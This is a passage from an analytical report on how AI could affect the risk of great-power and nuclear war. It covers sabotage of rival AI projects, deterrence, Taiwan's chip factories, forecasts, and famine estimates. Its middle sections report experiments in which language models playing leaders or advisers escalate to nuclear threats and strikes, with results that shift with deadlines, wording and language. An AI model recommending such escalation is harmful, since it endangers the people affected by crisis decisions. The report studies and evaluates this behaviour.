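Supporters reply that states will resort to sabotage whether or not anyone approves. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that no state could trust a rival that was the only one with superintelligence.

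The disagreement is largely about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment that gives one side absolute superiority. If he is right, no single advance would be worth starting a war to prevent. If AI research becomes automated and progress suddenly jumps, his argument is much weaker. The case for relying on sabotage would also be much weaker, because a rival would have very little time to notice and respond.

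### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hiding data centres, strengthening them or building spare ones. It is expensive, and the defending country has to pay in advance. It works poorly against hackers, because an attack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender forgot to protect.

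Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. American and Chinese military power probably does discourage large strikes on either country. But nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted file, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little to fear. Attacks small enough to hide may do less damage, though, which would make them less attractive.

Reassurance means making restraint more acceptable to the rival. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race for good might feel the same way. To reassure them, the US government could let companies from the two countries develop AI together, or open its own projects to outside scrutiny. It could even leave its data centres vulnerable, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

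These methods can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller finds few such drawbacks in spare capacity, which threatens nobody, or in better ways to trace cyberattacks, which make threats of punishment more believable and false accusations less likely.

Much of RAND's 2026 work builds on this kind of protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to ride out the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers became less afraid of a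 surprise attack once they knew their forces would survive it.

Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for a promise to be enough, but thinks it could be a basis for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some theoretical support. Root models the AI race as a series of games. When he includes dangers that build up as AI advances, such as misuse and loss of human control, they can create conditions for the players to cooperate.

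All of these plans take time, and spare data centres and power plants take years to build. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters now expect, most of the protection will come too late.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China could try to slow American AI without attacking the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that the American firm Nvidia designs, and makes the great majority of them in Taiwan. A blockade or a few missiles could stop production. The United States would lose more than China at first, because American export controls already keep the best chips from Chinese companies.

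A blockade of Taiwan would take a long time to slow a rival's AI, because data centres that already have their chips would keep running. It would do little to stop a breakthrough six months away. It would matter much more if the breakthrough were five years away, but then China would have less reason to panic. A blockade would also risk war with the United States and cripple China's own electronics industry, which buys many Taiwanese chips.

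AI is more likely to play a part in a war over Taiwan in other ways. Beijing has claimed the island since long before anyone worried about AGI, but it might change when it acts if it believed AI was about to strengthen the United States. Mueller notes that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force it to give in. Historians might then struggle to say whether AI had caused the war or the AI industry was only one of its targets.

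TSMC is also building factories in Arizona. As they grow, a blockade of Taiwan would do less to slow American AI, but the United States would have one less reason to defend the island.

### What would settle the question

An official red line would be the clearest sign that a government was prepared to attack, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced one. A statement would be strong evidence if it specified what kind of training run would lead to a response and what that response would be, while a vague warning that a rival must not seek dominance would mean little.

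Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter as much, and what they tell their own officials reveals more than what they tell the public. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of decisive disadvantage. If party leaders began to describe American AI in internal speeches as a threat to China's survival, the risk of an attack would be much higher than it looks today.

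Governments also reveal what they expect by how they spend money. If China started putting its largest data centres under mountains, or the United States surrounded its own with missile defences, that would suggest officials were taking the threat of an attack seriously. Shifting spy satellites and agents from watching military bases to watching AI laboratories would be a similar sign, though a less visible one.

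The best test of mutual sabotage would be a real case. If one side caught the other damaging a training run and responded only by expelling diplomats, that would support Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that sabotage can stay limited. If it responded with missiles, the critics would be right. If a company announced something that most experts accepted as AGI and its country's rivals did nothing, the prediction that states will not tolerate a monopoly would look wrong. But outsiders might struggle to tell whether a rival government had decided to wait or had secretly tried sabotage and failed.

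## Do AI models escalate when they advise on war?

A government might ask an AI for advice when deciding whether to attack a rival's AI projects, or when its radar shows incoming missiles. The nuclear powers' promises of human control mostly don't restrict such advice. Researchers have begun to test what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, recommend in a crisis, and whether people follow that advice.

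Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran some of the first of these experiments in 2024. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days and could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated, often suddenly and with no clear pattern. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

Those games had no human players. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' answers broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they changed with the details of the scenario. Players could not use nuclear weapons in this game, and the models are long out of date. Yet few researchers have compared newer models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026),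 which put several models through crisis exercises designed to train humans, describes systematic comparisons as "scarce".

### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

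On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose what it would really do, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They had 30 options, described in words:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return of all forces to where they were before the crisis
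- 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure
- ten nuclear options, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to destroying the enemy's capital and other cities.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

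### What the "95%" counts

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, which publicised the study, reported that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on military targets rather than on cities. But Payne's paper uses that figure, 20 of the 21 games, for two different things.

In one place, the figure is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in another it is the share in which a player reached a limited nuclear strike or any higher step. Two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy cities, so a game could count as nuclear "use" even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat before anyone had used one. If there were no other such cases, players used nuclear weapons in at least 17 games, or 81%.

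The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the games it played.

| Step reached, or a higher one | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Of the three all-out attacks, only Gemini's was deliberate. It chose to attack by the fourth turn of a game in which it had read that the enemy was about to launch. GPT-5.2's two attacks were accidents. In one of them, it had chosen several smaller strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities.

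### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the model holding more territory won. Deadlines hardly changed how forcefully Claude and Gemini acted on average, but they made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. Without a deadline, it lost every game against another model and went as far as a limited nuclear strike only 17% of the time. With a deadline, it went at least that far in every game and won 75% of them. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and Gemini twice treated its warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked.

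Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have concluded that it was safe. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, losing would mean prison or execution for the leaders of the model's country. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side stepped back only about a quarter of the time.

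### Did the game reward escalation?

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and the bigger the difference, the more it gained. Threats against cities gained much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. A player could win by destroying the enemy's cities, unless the enemy launched an all-out attack on the same turn. A real leader who did that would have killed millions of people and would have to fear retaliation from submarines.

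The stories pushed the models in the same direction. In one, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, the models read that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation". A concession in this game usually gave away territory for nothing in return, so the models' refusal to make one is weak evidence about real disputes, where a concession can be part of a deal. President Kennedy, for example, helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

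The rules do not explain everything, because the same rules led to very different games. In the story about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. This supports Payne's view that models have different strategic tendencies. But with only 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

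### A calmer result from 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. Two experts on international relations wrote its 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country made the decision and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them.

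The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers. The lowest and highest figures came from two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use more than 2% of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That may partly reflect real strategy, since weaker nuclear powers often rely on early threats. But the pattern may not hold in other tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier foreign policy benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

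Models often contradicted themselves too. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others, so an official who asked only once could get a nuclear threat or a conventional response by chance. Consistent models are not necessarily more cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

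### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because Payne counted whole games, each with many decisions, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.

A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still use nuclear weapons in many long games. Suppose it chooses nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, each independent of the others. A game of 16 turns, about the average in Payne's study, has 32 decisions because there are two players. The chance that at least one decision is nuclear use is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. If the model chose nuclear use 9% of the time, the chance would be 95%.

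Counting doesn't explain why the rate per decision would be 9% rather than 2%. Having an opponent probably explains some of the difference, since every nuclear move in Payne's games gave the other side a reason to respond in kind, whereas nobody responds in the benchmark. The benchmark also has no score, so a model gains nothing by recommending force.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports an even more extreme result from a third experiment, in which nine models were asked to advise a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, launching them won the game at once, and the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was already winning.

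The same model almost always recommended a nuclear attack in one experiment and almost never did in another. In Payne's games, it often went as far as a limited strike but never chose all-out war. No single percentage can therefore describe how likely it is to recommend nuclear use. Touchent's scenario does not apply to a president facing a nuclear-armed enemy, because that enemy could retaliate, but a president with a deadline might face something like Payne's.

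### The language and wording of the question

Touchent mainly wanted to know whether a model's advice depends on the language of the question. He asked each model the same questions in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times each, in scenarios where the country was losing, level or winning.

When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of the English runs but only 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was winning, the rate was 40% in English and 0% in Japanese. When it was losing, and launching was the only way to win, language made little difference. GPT-5.2 and four other models usually recommended launching in every language.

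Changing the language could make a model more or less cautious. When it was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended launching 53% of the time in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in both French and Portuguese.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, and this affected how often it launched more than the language of the question did. Given the same English question, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

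Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons pays more attention to their victims, and that the models learned to do the same. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned civilians and the moral consequences of an attack, though the question mentioned neither. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Another Claude model translated the questions, so differences in translation could also have affected the answers. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian, the languages that officials in Beijing and Moscow would presumably use.

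Small changes in wording can also affect how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game with one small model and added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider ways to de-escalate. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and no country used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for limits on language models in national security.

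But users can also push a model the other way. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their scenarios saying that the country's survival was in danger and a nuclear strike was possible. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear options four to eight percentage points more often. An official in a real crisis might well describe it in those terms without meaning to influence the answer. Elbaum and Panter's instruction would help only if someone remembered to include it or the government built it into the software.

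### Do people follow the advice?

Bad advice does no harm if officials ignore it. The best evidence on whether soldiers would ignore bad advice comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they had enough information to check the advice themselves.

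When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18%, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets were more willing to change their answer if they had read that their adviser was well tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine hardly mattered to them. These results fit the idea that training helps, though people who choose West Point may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

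The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it, which makes it weak evidence that they distrusted AI. But ignoring a machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

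Identifying an aircraft in a 12-minute survey is also much simpler than deciding whether to go to war. The cadets were students, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The AI did not argue with them, whereas a language model can give a general pages of fluent reasons for a mistaken recommendation.

Experience with a good system might make officials less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An intelligence officer who had received good advice from a language model for a year might therefore be especially likely to trust it when it was wrong.

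Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, who are closer to the people who would handle a crisis. Some had no AI, some used it as an aid, and some dealt with AI that could make decisions by itself. According to the university's Wilder School, where he teaches, people became hesitant and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as they would have without it.

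Both findings are somewhat reassuring. Hesitation gives people time to find mistakes, although it could be dangerous in a real attack. But people may not check an aid they treat as routine for errors, just as nobody at first checked the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship.

People may also like a machine's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a decision with an AI or another person, or got no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did when the decision had real rewards. They were ordinary people making personal decisions, so the result may not hold for officials facing an enemy.

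Even partial trust in an AI could worsen a nuclear crisis. *AI-nuclear integration*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an official who gets a false warning from an AI. The official might not order an attack, but might put nuclear forces on alert to be safe. The other side would see this as an unprovoked threat and could put its own forces on alert.

### Have researchers tested newer models?

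The three models in Payne's study have all had successors. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, published in May 2026, includes the newest models in any of these experiments. It tested eight, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about a dispute among allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the researchers primed them to think about coercion. Reminders of international norms strongly reduced escalation.

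So newer models' behavior still seems to depend heavily on how someone describes the situation. But escalation in this game meant military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or leaving the alliance, all of which fall far short of nuclear war. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, or how any later model would behave in them.

Developers could make their models more cautious about nuclear weapons, and some may already have done so. They would still have to check that the caution held in long games with a deadline, where GPT-5.2's caution did not hold.

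### What a better experiment would look like

These results are better compared with those of people in similar experiments than with the record of real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Leaders in real crises usually had days or weeks, and they had far more to lose than a model in a game. People in experiments are not always restrained either. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on survey experiments that began in 2019, finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons and warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis. So a model that changes its advice with the wording may be more like people than it seems.

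Jensen and colleagues suggest giving experts the same scenarios as the models. This would show whether a model that recommends nuclear threats 20% of the time is unusually aggressive, and whether five experts agree any more often than five runs of a model. It would also help to rerun Payne's games with rules that make nuclear war a disaster for both sides and let concessions lead to a settlement. If models still used nuclear weapons in most games, the objection that the game rewarded them for it would be much weaker.

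Neither test would show whether AI changes what governments do. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same crisis to teams of serving officers and officials, randomly assigned to have no AI, an AI that gave sound advice, or an AI that recommended escalation because of a hidden error. All the teams would face the same deadline, and those with an AI would use the software their government uses, with its own instructions and documents. The researchers would then compare how often each group escalated.

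If 20% of teams escalated without AI and 30% did so with the faulty adviser, such an experiment would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any government is likely to spare. Giving each team several short crises would reduce the number of teams needed, but officials who caught the AI in one mistake would probably trust it less afterwards.

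## How likely is a world war, and how much does AI add?

Experiments can show what an AI model recommends in a crisis, but not how often crises turn into world wars. Forecasters usually start from the base rate (how often an event has happened in the past) and then ask what has changed.

### How often great powers have fought

The political scientist Jack Levy counted 64 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975, most of them before 1700. The total depends on which states count as great powers. Levy's list, which Goldstein reprints, includes Sweden until 1721, leaves out the United States until 1898 and adds China in 1949. By that list, great powers fought eight or nine wars with one another between 1816 and 1953, from the Crimean War to the Korean War, depending on whether the foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War is included. That is about one every 16 years. They have fought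 none in the 73 years since, as the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969 killed too few people to count.

World wars are much rarer. The two undisputed ones both began in the last 126 years. Great powers also fought on several continents in the Seven Years' War of 1756–63 and the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon. Counting those makes four in 270 years, or about 1.5% a year. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly put the historical average at one or two very big wars a century.

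### Is the long peace a matter of luck?

Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace" because the strongest states have mostly avoided fighting one another, though many other countries have been at war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the change is real. He credits trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing distaste for war, and gives nuclear weapons less credit than Fearon does.

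Whether luck could explain the peace depends on which wars one counts. If great powers had kept going to war at the rate of 1816–1953, the chance of 73 years without such a war would be only about 1%. But if very big wars come twice a century, or about 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 is 0.98⁸¹, or about 19%, which is only weak evidence against a constant risk. The 1% figure also overstates the evidence that the risk has fallen. The count starts in 1953 because we already know that peace followed, and wars come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this simple calculation implies.

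*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) makes the most careful case for luck, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset tested two patterns that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed decades earlier. The first is that wars begin at random but at a steady average rate, which Clauset found to be one every 1.91 years. The second is that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor, about 3.4 by Clauset's estimates. Of 100 wars that each killed at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 would kill at least 100,000, nine at least a million and two or three at least 10 million.

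If human heights followed a power law with the same average as today, Clauset explains, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 cm tall. Someone measuring these people in random order could see thousands of tiny ones in a row and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

Clauset then simulated alternative histories. He kept the dates of the 95 wars but gave each a death toll drawn at random from the real ones. Only five wars between 1940 and 2003 were "large", meaning that they killed at least 26,625 soldiers, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. Yet 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, even though the underlying risk of war never changed. The same model gives a 43% chance per century, or a little under 0.6% a year, of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

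Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb similarly concluded that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless because big wars are so far apart, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods.

*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) does find a likely decline in how deadly wars are, but only relative to the world's population. It analysed 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. With raw death tolls, the probability of a decline never rose above 37%. Dividing each toll by the world's population raised the probability above 66%, the paper's threshold for calling a decline likely, and the best estimate for the date of the change was 1947. Clauset objects to this adjustment because it assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. The adjusted figures are relevant to a person's chance of dying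 in a war, but much less to the chance that a world war begins.

Clauset's method also has a weakness, because his model ignores who is fighting. A war between Iran and Iraq counts the same as one between the United States and the Soviet Union, so a change that affected only nuclear powers could easily go unnoticed. He accepts that the risk may have fallen, and concludes only that it can't have fallen dramatically. He calculates that if the present pattern continued, it would take about another 100 years to prove a change by the usual statistical standard. Braumoeller estimated 70 to 75 years. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset said that a model that included who fought and why might need less time.

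Governments can't wait a century for proof, but they can adjust their estimates a little without it. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of a huge war was equally likely to have stayed at 2% or fallen to 0.5%. The chance of going 81 years without such a war was 19% at the higher risk and 67% at the lower one, so that person should now be about 77% confident in the lower figure. Weighting the two risks by their updated probabilities gives about 0.8% a year, which is less than half the old rate but still about 8% a decade.

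Smaller wars have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, breaking the record set the year before (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, finds that they took place in 35 countries. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023, and they included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Great powers did not fight one another directly. In Kempkey and colleagues' model of regional wars, the rise from 61 conflicts to 65 would by itself make a great-power war only about 7% more likely.

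### What forecasters expect

Several projects have asked people for probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, worked with the Open Nuclear Network on a larger survey, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, thousands of people have answered *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and several hundred have answered *Will a world war begin before 2151?*.

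| Event | Asked | Forecasters | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050 | 2022 | 12 nuclear experts; 88 superforecasters | 3.4%; 1.8% |
| The same by 2100 | 2022 | The same groups | 8%; 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 2024 | 110 experts; 41 superforecasters; 401 members of the public | 5%; 1%; 10% |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills 500 people in a year, before 2030 | 2024 | Some of the same experts; some of the same superforecasters | 5%; 1.8% |
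| Fighting between China and the United States kills 500 people in a year, before 2030 | 2024 | Some of the same experts; some of the same superforecasters | 10%; 6% |
| World War Three before 2050 | September 2026 | 3,300 Metaculus users | 22% |
| A world war before 2151 | January 2025 | 408 Metaculus users | 60% |

The Metaculus forecast for 2050 implies about a 1.1% chance of a world war each year. The 2024 forecasts of nuclear catastrophe imply about 0.25% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a world war might not involve nuclear weapons. But the Metaculus rules, quoted in Mantic's *When will World War Three start*, require at least 10 million deaths. If the superforecasters and the Metaculus users were both right, nearly all third world wars would kill at least 10 million people without nuclear weapons killing that many. More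 likely, one of the groups is wrong.

Past forecasts don't settle whether the experts or the superforecasters are more reliable. In 2005, 79 specialists in security and nuclear weapons gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. That is only weak evidence against them, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. Superforecasters have the better record, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. The experts also disagree widely. In 2024, a quarter put the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more.

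### How much of the risk forecasters attribute to AI

None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much of the risk comes from AI, and neither does Kempkey and colleagues' model. The closest estimate comes from Williams and colleagues, who asked experts and superforecasters how much the risk of nuclear catastrophe would fall if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly assessed the dangers of AI in nuclear command and suspended its riskiest uses there. The median expert expected a fall of 20%, which would cut a 5% risk to 4%, and the median superforecaster expected 7%. Both groups thought a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis would help more.

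These figures don't measure AI's share of the risk. The policy would leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and it would not affect AI in conventional forces or a race to superintelligence. It might also reduce dangers that AI had not yet created. The median survey participant would not change the forecast at all if missile submarines became easier to detect, which some fear AI will bring about.

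In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, asked professional forecasters from Metaculus about the use of neural networks in nuclear command. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports a 20% chance that the United States would adopt them by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. For China the figure was 15%. Secrecy is a large part of why these figures are not higher. One forecaster thought China 70% likely to adopt the technology but gave only a 15% chance that anyone outside would find out. Adoption could also mean using a neural network only to clean up a noisy signal, which is very different from starting a war.

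Metaculus lists the approach of AGI among the factors that make a world war more likely, but doesn't say how much it matters. In November 2024, the median forecast from 36 people on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* was 10%. That is about 2.1% a year, twice the rate implied by the forecast for 2050. The difference doesn't show that AGI doubles the risk, because the AGI question was answered by a much smaller group, nearly two years earlier, and it covers wars with any cause, including a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI.

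### Would the war have happened without AI?

AI adds to the risk of a world war only through wars that would not have happened without it. It is not enough for AI to have played a part. If China had already decided to invade Taiwan in the spring, and a faulty AI report led it to invade in February, AI would have changed when the war began, but not whether it happened. The war would still count as an addition in a forecast that ended in March, because without AI it would have begun after that.

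Any estimate of how many wars AI adds must also subtract the wars it prevents, although nobody will see those. Suppose that 49 of 1,000 versions of the next decade without AI contain a world war. If AI prevented ten of those wars, perhaps by exposing false alarms, and caused 34 new ones, there would be 73. Historians might find that AI had contributed to 60 of the 73, because every army would be using it by then, but the net addition would be 24.

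The test is easiest to apply to a sudden mistake. If AI reported missiles that did not exist, and a president retaliated at a time when there was no serious crisis, the war would almost certainly not have happened without the error. The test is much harder to apply to a race for AI. Without AI, the United States and China might still compete over chips, ships or space, and one of those rivalries might have led to the same war.

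### A ten-year calculation

Suppose the chance of a world war without AI is 0.5% a year. This assumed rate is close to Clauset's rate for a war as deadly as the Second World War and lies between the Metaculus and expert forecasts. The chance of avoiding a world war for ten years is then 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one is about 4.9%.

If AI raises the yearly chance of a world war by half, to 0.75%, the ten-year chance becomes 1 − 0.9925¹⁰, or about 7.3%. AI would account for 2.4 percentage points of that, or about a third.

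The table shows the ten-year chance of a world war under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance without AI | AI reduces it by a fifth | AI has no effect | AI raises it by half | AI triples it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 46.1% |

The starting risk matters as much as AI's effect. If the yearly risk of a world war is 0.1%, tripling it adds only two percentage points to the risk over the decade. If the yearly risk is 2%, raising it by half adds eight points. Two people who agree about AI's effect could therefore disagree about how much danger it adds, because one thinks nuclear deterrence is reliable and the other thinks the world has avoided war by luck.

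The ten-year risk also depends on when AI raises the yearly risk. If AI raised it by half, but only in the last five years of the decade, the ten-year risk would be 6.1% rather than 7.3%. The race argument implies that most of the danger would fall in a short period when one side seems close to a breakthrough. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.5% except for one year at 5%, the ten-year risk would be about 9.2%, and nearly half of it would come from AI.

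The starting figure also has to exclude the effect of AI. The Metaculus users who gave 22% had presumably considered AI already, so raising their figure by half to account for AI would count its effect twice.

### How many people could die

A war between great powers could be fairly small. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran a war game on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and reported the results in 2023. Three weeks of simulated fighting typically killed about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops. A conventional world war would be far worse. The First World War killed 15 to 20 million people and the Second at least 60 million. The share of the world's population killed in the Second would be more than 200 million people today, but war deaths do not simply grow with population, so this is a poor guide to how many another world war would kill.

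Nuclear weapons could kill that many in a day. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO that began with a single warning shot. The simulated war killed 34 million people and injured 57 million in its first few hours, not counting fallout. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled a larger exchange in which American and Russian weapons directly killed 360 million people.

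Most deaths in the study by Xia and colleagues come later, from hunger. Soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that normally washes it out and block sunlight for years. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after a large one between India and Pakistan. A war with 100 small weapons would kill 27 million people directly and leave another 255 million without food two years later.

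Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated an exchange of 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so there was little cooling. Alan Robock, who co-wrote the famine study, and his colleagues replied that the simulated target resembled an American suburb, with much less to burn than a crowded city in India or Pakistan. A team at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the amount of fuel on the ground could determine the outcome. Of the two cities attacked with nuclear weapons, only Hiroshima had a firestorm.

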